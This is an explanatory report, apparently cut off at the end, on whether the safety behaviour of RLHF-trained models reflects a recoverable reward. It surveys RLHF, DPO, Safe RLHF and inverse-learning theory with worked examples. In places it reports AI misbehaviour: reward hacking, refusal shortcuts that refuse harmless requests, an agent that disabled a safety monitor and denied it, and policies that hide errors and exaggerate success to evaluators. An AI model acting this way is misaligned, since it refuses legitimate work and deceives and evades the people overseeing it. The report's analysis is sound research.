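# Does the safety behaviour of RLHF-trained models amount to a learned reward that can be recovered?

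## How safety behaviour is trained, and three meanings of "a learned reward"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that score well on a reward. The reward is a number assigned by a second model, which is trained on people's comparisons of outputs. Companies that build AI assistants use RLHF and related methods to make a model follow instructions and refuse requests that could lead to harm.

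Suppose an assistant explains which command to use when asked "How do I kill a process that has frozen on my laptop?" but declines when asked "How do I kill my flatmate without getting caught?" Both questions contain the word "kill", so that word alone cannot account for the difference. One natural explanation is that training has given the model a scale of better and worse replies, on which helping with the laptop ranks above refusing and refusing ranks above helping with the murder. If a single such scale lay behind all of a model's safety behaviour, an outsider who saw enough replies might be able to reconstruct it, much as an economist estimates a shopper's preferences from till receipts. This would be a case of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it.

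The training procedure for these models uses a reward, often several, but that doesn't show that the finished model has one that could be recovered. We start with what developers do during training.

### From human comparisons to an aligned model

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward and the system learns by trial and error to collect more of it. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write such a reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two groups that independently proposed, in 2011, to infer the objective from people's preferences between behaviours. According to the survey, comparisons came to be preferred over demonstrations because judging a behaviour is easier than performing it, and because it is generally impossible to identify a reward robustly from demonstrations.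 The second problem also applies to a researcher who tries to infer a reward from a finished model's outputs, since those outputs are demonstrations too.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step recipe that turned GPT-3, a text-predicting model from OpenAI, into an assistant called InstructGPT.

The work began with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these replies on roughly 13,000 prompts. This step uses no reward, and the model learns to predict the contractors' text just as it earlier learned to predict text from the internet.

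Next came the comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons. To turn these into scores, researchers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of choice. It supposes that each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

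$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be picked. With a gap of 1, people pick the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Since only gaps matter, adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

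The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It was trained to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the reply the contractor preferred and $y_l$ is the one rejected. The resulting score summarises the judgements of contractors who often disagreed, agreeing with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted choices with 72.4% accuracy for contractors whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% for new contractors.

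Finally, the researchers optimised the assistant against the reward model. Seen as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability, the assistant is a policy, written $\pi$, and training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence between the policy and the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can move into regions where the reward model is unreliable and gives poor replies high scores. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The penalty also keeps the model's replies varied.

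Two details of this recipe make it harder to recover a reward from the finished model. First, the base model in the formula has already been through supervised fine-tuning, so it has learned refusals by imitation before any reward applies. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes an open model from Meta, illustrates supervised fine-tuning with a user who wants a brutal, sweary roast and a model answer that declines. A reward computed from the change that RLHF made would miss whatever the model had learned from such examples. Second, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective for most of their models, rewarding the models for still predicting ordinary text well, because RLHF alone had damaged performance on some standard language tasks. Part of the difference between the base and aligned models therefore has nothing to do with what the contractors preferred.

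The contractors' comparisons also did not measure safety alone. The criteria conflicted when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and Ouyang and colleagues had contractors put helpfulness first while collecting training data. In the final evaluations, they had contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since that was what the researchers really cared about. Even a perfect reconstruction of InstructGPT's reward would therefore have recovered a standard that its makers did not fully endorse.

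Many developers now skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution: each reward has one best policy, and from that policy and the base model one can calculate back to the reward, up to the arbitrary zero point for each prompt. So they put the policy where the reward used to stand in the Bradley-Terry loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the comparisons themselves by minimising the average of

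$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Without this weighting, training could cause the model to degenerate. On sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older procedure.

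The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is probably the most quotable statement of the view this report examines. It is meant mathematically, in that the ratio between two models' probabilities replaces the reward in the equations. The derivation does not describe what happens inside the network when it refuses a request.

### Three things that go by the name of reward

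This report has so far used "reward" in more than one sense. The *training reward* is the score or scores that developers used to train the model. It is defined outside the model, by the weights of a reward model or a few lines of code, and a developer who kept the files can look it up.

The *implied reward* is the reward that would explain the change from the base model to the aligned model. Anyone who has the probabilities that both models give to a reply can compute it from their ratio, whatever the training method was. Even a model trained only to imitate written refusals has an implied reward relative to its base model, although its training used no reward. The existence of an implied reward is therefore not evidence that the model pursues anything.

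An *internal reward* would be a quantity represented inside the network that tracks reward and drives the model's behaviour. Whether a given model has one is an empirical question that the training files and output probabilities do not settle. A *recovered reward* is a researcher's estimate, made from a model's behaviour, and it could be an estimate of any of these rewards. Researchers who claim to have recovered "the reward" therefore need to say which one they mean.

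A model could have a training reward and an implied reward but no internal one. Suppose developers give a point for each refusal of a harmful request and each answer to a harmless one. In their data, every harmful request containing "kill" also mentions a person, and every harmless one mentions software or weeds. The network can get every point by learning to start its reply with "I'm sorry" when "kill" appears near a word for a person. The training reward is the developers' scoring rule. The implied reward also exists, and it ranks refusal high for the flatmate question because the aligned model gives refusal a far greater probability than the base model did. But the network needs only a detector for the word pattern and a stock phrase, and nothing inside it has to represent harm avoided or points expected. If asked how the flatmate gets killed in chapter nine of a detective novel, this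 model refuses, although the developers' scoring rule would count the refusal as a mistake.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, call such shortcuts "refusal shortcuts" and argue that safety training without explicit reasoning often leaves a model with memorised trigger patterns. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges in general terms that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then misbehave in new situations. Neither source says how common this is, and Zhang and colleagues had a reason to stress the problem because they were recommending their own method.

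If anything in the network that raises the probability of refusing counts as a reward, then the claim that a model has an internal reward for safety means only that the model refuses. This is the problem with treating a detector joined to a habit as a crude internal reward, as a defender of the reward view might.

### Recipes with more than one reward

The idea of a single training reward fits InstructGPT fairly well, but by 2023 it already fit other models poorly. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, on different mixtures of comparison data. They then refined the assistant in rounds, partly by reinforcement learning and partly by rejection sampling, which means generating several replies and training on the one that scores best. As the assistant improved, they kept collecting new comparisons so that the reward models would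 stay accurate on the text it produced. The rewards changed as the assistant did, so a Llama 2 chat model is the product of a series of helpfulness and safety rewards.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) made the separation formal. The method uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, and it looks for the most helpful policy whose average cost stays below a threshold $d$. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the combined objective as the average of

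$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big(c(x,y) - d\big)$$

with a KL penalty to hold the policy near the base model. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the exchange rate between help and harm, and nobody fixes it beforehand. The algorithm updates the model and $\lambda$ in turn, using a running average of recent costs, so that safety weighs more heavily when the policy is over its limit. It also divides the combined signal by $1+\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the two scores count equally, and at $\lambda = 4$ the cost carries four fifths of the weight. A reply that was worth reinforcing early in training may be worth suppressing later, with neither the reward model nor the cost model having changed at all. The limit also applies to the average over all prompts, so no individual reply has to satisfy it.

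Later variants move further from a single score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists some that replace the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the base model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation, so the system refuses requests even though its network has learned nothing new about refusing.

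AlphaAlign (July 2025) uses a reward simple enough to calculate by hand. The model must write out its safety reasoning and then an answer. One check awards points for following this format. Another compares the answer with a list of stock refusals, adding points if the model refused a harmful prompt and subtracting them if it refused a harmless one. If each check is worth one point, a well-formatted refusal earns 2 on the flatmate question and a well-formatted answer earns 1. On the laptop question, a well-formatted refusal earns 0 and a well-formatted answer earns 1, plus a possible bonus for helpfulness. The reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning. Fewer than 200 steps of training produced substantial improvements. The safety half of the reward uses a label marking each prompt as harmful or harmless, rather than human comparisons.

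For each harmless prompt, the model produces a group of answers, a separate reward model scores them, and an answer earns a helpfulness bonus only to the extent that it beats the group's average. The same explanation of how to stop a frozen process could earn a good bonus early in training, when the other answers in its group are poor, and nothing later, when they have improved. So even in principle, no fixed table could list what each reply to each prompt was worth.

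By 2026, much of this training was based on written documents. One way to turn a document into a reward is AI feedback, in which a language model compares responses in place of a person. Rafailov and colleagues described this in 2023, with the model using a written rubric to generate preference data on attributes such as safety or harmlessness. Anthropic guides the behaviour of its Claude models with a written "constitution". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), saw a similarity between that approach and OpenAI's latest revision of its own document, the Model Spec. Another method is to train a model to reason about written safety rules before it replies. OpenAI describes one such technique, deliberative alignment, as helpful but incomplete.

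The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and in March 2026 the company called it a target to train toward and evaluate against. OpenAI said that no single method teaches everything in it, because following instructions, keeping to safety boundaries, personality and expressing uncertainty often need different techniques and fail in different ways. Users and developers can change the defaults in the Model Spec but cannot override a small set of hard prohibitions. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse. If a user asks to be roasted, the model should generally go along with it, whereas Meta's researchers had used the opposite answer as an illustration three years earlier. A reward recovered from one company's model would therefore partly reflect that company's policy at the time.

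OpenAI also revised its policy on October 29, 2026, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) points out that these values are "frequently in conflict" and that the document is necessarily about trade-offs. Mowshowitz also notes that the spec still relies on rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character, and that the revision moved the control of side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override.

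Little is public about how a document like OpenAI's Model Spec becomes a training signal. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI has been exploring new training methods to help models learn the values and will share results later. The company also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that, a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed an incident in which an AI agent of its own took out a safety monitor and later denied it. The Spec is good evidence of what OpenAI intends, but rather weak evidence of what any particular model has learned.

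Many models were trained on more than one signal, so they have no single training reward to recover. Some had two reward models, some had a reward and a cost whose relative weight changed during training, and some had a scoring rule combined with comparisons among answers. Often a stage of imitation came first. Outsiders cannot tell how many signals were used for most commercial assistants, because companies do not publish their full training recipes.

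A single function might still summarise the result. A weighted sum of two scores is also a score, and a rule that no instruction may override behaves, in practice, much like a very large penalty. A reward can also include exceptions that depend on context, because it is a function of both the reply and the prompt, and the prompt includes the context. In Safe RLHF, one could fix $\lambda$ at its last value and write down $r - \lambda c$, and that function might describe the finished model's choices quite well. However, it would reflect the balance between help and harm when training stopped, which may differ from the balance that shaped most of what the model learned.

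## Theory: what a model's outputs can reveal about a reward

A researcher who infers a reward from behaviour usually has to guess how the agent turns its reward into actions. KL-penalised training leaves less to guess because it has an exact solution, which DPO also uses. But calculating the reward from that solution requires knowing the base model and β, and assumes that training reached its optimum. The same calculation also gives a reward for models that were never trained on one.

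### From a reward to a policy and back

For a single prompt $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\text{base}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the usual RLHF objective with the KL divergence written out. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into something to minimise, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

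$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\text{base}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The products in the denominator are positive but need not add up to 1. Call their sum $Z(x)$ and divide each product by it. The result is a proper probability distribution:

$$\text{aligned}(y\mid x)=\frac{\text{base}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \text{base}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

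The expression to minimise is now the KL divergence of $\pi$ from this distribution, minus $\ln Z(x)$. The term $\ln Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is the aligned distribution itself. Rafailov and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix and credit the result to earlier work.

In other words, ideal training multiplies the base probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. A small β makes the multipliers extreme, while a large one leaves the model close to where it started. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

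$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\text{aligned}(y\mid x)}{\text{base}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

Anyone who has both models and knows β can compute the log ratio. They can't compute the other term, because calculating $Z(x)$ requires the reward they are trying to recover. But that term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which response ranks highest.

### A worked example

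A real model can produce vastly more texts, but three responses to one harmful request are enough to illustrate the formula. The example uses β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

| Response | Base | Aligned | Aligned ÷ base | Implied reward | Implied reward, assuming a uniform base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.21 | −0.154 | −0.080 |
| Partly comply | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.069 | −0.120 |
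| Refuse | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 0.110 | 0.081 |

For refusal, the calculation is 0.1 × ln(0.75/0.25) = 0.110. These figures omit the unknown constant, so only the differences between them are meaningful. Partial compliance is the aligned model's rarest response, but its implied reward is almost as high as refusal's because training doubled its probability. The implied reward measures the proportional change in a response's probability during training, so a rare response can still have a high one.

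Suppose an outsider can't see the base model and assumes that it gave each response a probability of one third. The last column shows the resulting scores. Full compliance now ranks above partial compliance, reversing their earlier order, although the aligned model hasn't changed.

A wrong guess can also reverse the conclusion about refusal. Suppose supervised fine-tuning had already taught the base model to refuse this request 90% of the time, with 5% for each of the other responses. The implied rewards would then be 0.110 for complying, 0.069 for partly complying and −0.018 for refusing. RLHF would have made an overcautious model less cautious, and the implied reward would be highest for complying even though the model still refuses 75% of the time.

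Not knowing β is a smaller problem. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 instead of 0.1 for summarisation, and with that value every implied reward in the table becomes five times as large. The ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same, but the preferences appear stronger. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between refusing and complying implies that people would choose the refusal about 57% of the time if β is 0.1, and about 79% if it is 0.5.

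Because $Z(x)$ is missing, implied rewards can't be compared between prompts. Suppose both models, when asked how to stop a frozen process on a laptop, explain with probability 0.9 and refuse with probability 0.1. Every log ratio is then zero. The training reward could have been five for both replies or minus five for both, since ideal training leaves the model unchanged in either case. The difference between this zero and the 0.110 for refusing the harmful request therefore doesn't show that the developers valued the refusal more. For the same reason, implied rewards alone can't be used to rank requests by how harmful they were under the training reward.

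### When training stops short of the optimum

Developers stop training when the results look good or the budget runs out, and neither guarantees an optimum. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, rewrote the training objective in a form that shows what this does to the formula. For any policy $\pi$, the objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the optimum $\pi^*$. Training therefore amounts to closing the distance to $\pi^*$, and whatever distance remains turns up as an error in the implied reward:

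$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\text{base}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-\beta\ln Z(x)+\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

The last term differs between responses, so it does not cancel when one compares them. Suppose the aligned probabilities in the table are the true optimum, but training stopped at 0.40 for complying, 0.05 for partly complying and 0.55 for refusing. The implied rewards are then −0.056, 0.000 and 0.079. Partial compliance was nearly as good as refusal under the training reward, but it is closer to compliance under the half-trained model's implied reward. The error can't be detected from the outputs, because the half-trained model is the exact optimum for this slightly different reward.

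The β in the training code may not describe the finished model well either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses how to steer text predictors safely, observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. It adds that the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, already discourages large steps. A developer could therefore set β to zero, stop early, and get a model that looks as if it was trained with a penalty.

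Even unlimited training might not help if the network cannot represent the optimum. Adding terms to the training objective, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they mixed ordinary text prediction into InstructGPT's training, changes the optimum. If a developer trains in rounds, each with a penalty for moving away from the model it started with, the log ratios add up. With the same β throughout, comparing the last model with the first gives the sum of the rounds' rewards, but not any single round's reward.

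### Why an implied reward always exists

For any two policies that give every response some probability, we can define a reward $r$ as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the second policy to the first. Multiplying the first policy by $e^{r/\beta}$ then gives exactly the second, so $Z(x)$ equals 1 and the second policy is the optimum for this reward with the first as its base. Rafailov and colleagues proved that for every reward, there is a policy that represents it up to a constant for each prompt. Their argument also works in reverse, so every policy has a corresponding reward.

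The construction doesn't depend on how the second policy was produced. If an engineer adds random noise to a network's weights, the damaged network is the optimum for some reward. If we swap the two models and take the aligned model as the starting point, the base model in the table is the exact optimum for the negative of the implied reward, although no one trained it to comply with harmful requests.

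Cohen and colleagues found the same thing while designing a training method for models that write programs. They treated the log ratio at each token, or word fragment, as an estimate of how much that token improves the prospects of the whole response, and added these up to estimate the value of a half-finished answer. Such estimates normally have to be consistent from one step to the next, and other methods train models to make them so. They proved that estimates built from log ratios are always consistent, whatever the network's weights. An implied reward's internal consistency is therefore no evidence for it, and only comparison with an outside reward, such as whether the finished program passes its tests, can show that the estimates are wrong.

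Filtering the base model's responses can reproduce the aligned model's behaviour without changing the network. Suppose the filter accepts every refusal, two thirds of the partly compliant drafts and one in fourteen of the compliant ones, and the base model writes a new draft after each rejection. About a third of all drafts pass. Of these, 15% are compliant, 10% are partly compliant and 75% are refusals, which exactly matches the aligned model's probabilities. An observer who sees only the outputs cannot distinguish the filtered base model from the aligned model.

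### Training as Bayesian inference

Filtering and KL-penalised training produce the same distribution over outputs because both carry out the same calculation. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes that calculation as updating a belief. The base model is the prior, a probability for each text before any evidence. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ serves as the evidence, and the aligned model is the posterior. In the table, the base model's odds of refusing rather than complying are 0.25 to 0.70. The reward factor favours refusing by 14 to 1, and multiplying the two gives the aligned model's odds of 5 to 1. β determines how strong the evidence is. In Cohen and colleagues' programming tasks, a working program earns 0 and a failed one −1, so with β at 0.1 the update divides the odds of a failed program relative to a working one by more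 than 20,000.

The mathematics behind this was familiar from other fields. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it is the standard justification of variational inference, a method of approximating posteriors. Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for language models. An agent that only maximises reward would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This would be bad even with a perfect reward, since people want varied answers. Researchers have seen models lose fluency and variety in this way in tasks from translation to writing code. The KL penalty prevents this. Generative distributional control, which steers the model towards a target distribution and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution,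 not because it maximises reward.

If that is right, an aligned model is better described as a text predictor that has updated on some evidence than as an agent pursuing a score. But both descriptions give identical output probabilities, so its outputs cannot be evidence for one over the other. The argument is mainly about which framework helps researchers design better methods. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it has gaps; for example, it does not explain why average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

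The Bayesian reading separates two ways training can go wrong. Developers may choose a bad target, because the reward misses what people care about, or training may fail to reach a good one. Either could produce a strange implied reward, and a researcher who has only the finished model cannot tell which did.

### Three tests that give the claim content

Every model has an implied reward, so the claim that safety behaviour optimises a learned reward has to mean something stronger. The claim is substantive if the reward is simple, it predicts what the model does on new prompts, and changing it changes the model's behaviour.

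Requiring the reward to be simple excludes rewards that merely copy the behaviour. A table of the log ratios between the two policies for every prompt and response, for example, only restates those policies. A rule such as "one point for leaving a would-be attacker without usable help, one point for helping anyone else" meets the requirement because it is short and covers an enormous number of cases.

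MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a way to make this more exact. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Take a candidate utility function $U$, which scores outcomes as a reward does. For each level of competence, work out how an agent pursuing $U$ would act if its behaviour were otherwise as random as possible. Then find the level that best predicts the actual system and see how far it beats random guessing:

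$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ln \pi_{U,\beta}(\text{action})-\ln\frac{1}{\text{number of actions}}\right]$$

In this formula β stands for competence, so a higher value means a more reliable agent. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69. Because the formula searches over all values of β, doubling the utility function does not change the score, which removes the scale problem from the worked example.

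On its own, the measure can still give trivial results. If the set of utility functions is flexible enough, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text would not be very informative. They suggest either defining the utility function over something other than the system's own actions or penalising complicated utility functions. For refusals, a researcher might define it over whether the person asking ends up with a workable plan for harm, an outcome that depends on the model's text but is separate from it.

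In a small experiment in the same paper, an agent crosses a grid of 4 by 10 squares to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the goal area, the agent's score for that goal fell, because more policies would have reached it anyway. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to pursue a narrower goal than the one it had. By the same logic, avoiding bomb instructions is weak evidence of a goal, since almost any text avoids them. A safety-trained model might also fit "produce a stock refusal" better than it fits anything its developers wanted. MacDermott and colleagues tested the method only in small grids and say it may require too much computation for large systems.

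Predicting the model's behaviour on new prompts is a harder test, provided that the rival explanations predict different behaviour on them. For the model that refuses whenever "kill" appears near a word for a person, a reward for withholding help from attackers fits the training prompts as well as a reward for reacting to the word pattern. Only a case like the detective novel distinguishes the two, so correct predictions on ordinary requests and obviously criminal ones are weak evidence for a recovered reward.

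The remaining test is to intervene on the reward and see whether behaviour changes, but what this shows depends on the kind of reward. If researchers change a training reward and train again, the model will almost certainly change, which shows only that training works. An implied reward is calculated from behaviour, so changing it changes behaviour by definition. The test is informative when researchers first locate an internal reward, using evidence other than the outputs it is supposed to explain, and then alter it while leaving the rest of the network alone. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions may separate true goals from spurious ones that happen to predict behaviour well in familiar circumstances, and that methods based on the network's internals may eventually have an advantage over purely behavioural measures.

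### What unlimited data would leave open

All three tests require a candidate reward to examine. Theorists have also asked how far unlimited data would narrow down the candidates. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identified a problem they called degeneracy, in which the observed behaviour is optimal for a large set of rewards. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which is always a solution because every policy is optimal under it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. As a heuristic remedy, Ng and Russell favoured rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

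KL-penalised training rules out a zero reward without a heuristic if the model has changed, because the optimum under a zero reward is the base model itself. The model's behaviour is informative about the reward because the penalty makes the size of each change in probability depend on the size of the reward.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what several kinds of data cannot determine about a reward. They treat each kind of data as a function that turns a reward into observations, so no amount of that data can distinguish two rewards that produce the same observations. They study decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions. For a chatbot, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

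| What the researcher observes | Which rewards still fit |
|---|---|
| A policy that mixes all of the best actions and takes no others | Any reward that makes the same actions best |
| A noisy policy that prefers better actions more strongly | Rewards that differ by potential shaping or by redistribution over next states |
| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences | Rewards that give each possible sequence the same total, up to one constant |

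Noisy behaviour reveals more about a reward than perfect behaviour does. A model that always refuses shows only that refusal ranks first. If a model instead refuses 75% of the time, complies 15% of the time and does something in between 10% of the time, those frequencies also show how much higher refusal ranks than the other responses, provided one knows the base model.

Potential shaping means assigning an arbitrary number $\Phi$ to each state and adding $\gamma\Phi(\text{next state})-\Phi(\text{current state})$ to the reward for each step, where $\gamma$ discounts the future. Redistribution over next states means changing rewards in ways that leave the average for each action the same. When a model only writes text, the chosen token determines the next state, so redistribution makes no difference, but shaping still does. Without discounting, the added amounts cancel along a response, except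 for one number that depends on the prompt, which is the per-prompt constant from the worked example. Shaping can therefore move reward from the last word of a refusal to the first without changing behaviour. A large log ratio on the opening "Sorry" may show that this word determines the outcome, but it doesn't show that the training reward was given there.

A lemma in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows the same ambiguity. If an agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform base, the logarithm of its policy is itself a valid reward. In the worked example, the logarithms of the aligned probabilities, scaled by 0.1, are −0.190, −0.230 and −0.029. Each is 0.110 below the figure in the uniform-base column, so the gaps between outputs are the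 same. A researcher who recovers this reward has recovered the model's output probabilities, including the effects of every habit the model picked up before its safety training.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that this reward still gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, because every other valid reward shifts the value of all policies by the same amount. The result holds only if the environment and the discounting stay the same. If an assistant gains the ability to send email, or its users begin to respond differently, rewards that used to rank policies the same way may rank them differently. Skalse and colleagues note that observing an agent in several tasks can shrink the set of candidate rewards.

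Researchers who need a single answer can impose a normalisation, for example by setting the reward of one reference action to zero in every state. If refusal is the reference in the worked example, complying scores −0.264 and partly complying −0.041. Rewards for different prompts then look comparable, but only because the researcher has assigned the same reward to refusing to help with a frozen process and refusing to help with a murder. Van der Laan and colleagues also point out that behaviour does not separate the scale of the reward from the amount of randomness, so β remains unknown.

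The third row of the table is the most encouraging for RLHF, because its reward models learn from comparisons of complete responses. But it assumes that people see everything relevant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when they don't. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. An evaluator who sees no error and assumes that all went well prefers the run in which the assistant hid a failure. Standard RLHF then learns how good each run looks to the evaluator, and a policy that maximises this will exaggerate its success, go to needless lengths to make a good impression, or both. If researchers know exactly what evaluators believe about the parts they cannot see, they can sometimes recover the true values, but in other realistic cases an ambiguity remains that no amount of feedback can remove. Even a perfectly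 reconstructed training reward may therefore describe what looked safe to the people who compared the outputs.

### Separating a goal from the way an agent pursues it

All of these results assume that we know how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were concerned with people, whose mistakes are systematic, and they split behaviour into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into a policy. A researcher sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

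Without assumptions about the planner, any reward is compatible with any policy, because some planner produces the observed policy whatever reward it receives. For example, three uninformative explanations perfectly fit a model that refuses harmful requests. The model may have no reward and a planner that refuses such requests whatever the reward. It may get one point for whatever it does and have a planner that picks the most rewarding action. Or it may get one point for everything it avoids and have a planner that picks the least rewarding action.

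Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favours the three unhelpful pairs. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward together. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the unhelpful pairs contain almost nothing else. A sensible account of an agent's goals and biases has to be longer. For every sensible account, there is also one of about equal length in which both the reward and the planner have their signs reversed. The theorem is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language to favour any answer. Still, observing the agent more does not help, even in many different environments.

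The result has less force for language models in one respect, because developers wrote the RLHF objective, whereas nobody designed the human planner. A researcher who asks only about the implied reward can assume the planner is exact optimisation with a KL penalty, which removes the ambiguity. The ambiguity returns when the question is whether the network itself pursues a reward, because the training objective doesn't determine what kind of process training produces.

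Armstrong and Mindermann also require the reward to match the whole policy exactly. MacDermott and colleagues' measure lets a researcher instead accept a short reward that gets most cases right. The three tests then deal with two of the unhelpful explanations. If refusal is a habit with no reward behind it, intervening on any supposed internal reward will have no effect. If the reward merely copies the model's behaviour, it takes as long to describe as the behaviour itself, and someone who knows only part of the behaviour cannot use it to predict the rest.

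The reversed pair passes all three tests, because it is equally simple, predicts the same behaviour and responds to interventions in the same way. For forecasting, it makes no difference whether a model is described as maximising safety points or minimising danger points, and Safe RLHF already uses a danger score, which it calls a cost. But if someone trained a new model to maximise the reversed reward, forgetting that it came with a reversed planner, they would be rewarding danger.

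Mistakes about the planner can also be less extreme. Skalse's Oxford thesis, *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for how far an agent can depart from each standard behavioural model before that model leads to false conclusions about the reward. In the worked example, using the wrong β is a mild error because it rescales the reward without changing the ranking. Using the wrong base model is more serious because it can change the ranking.

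### Whether a reward needs to be unique

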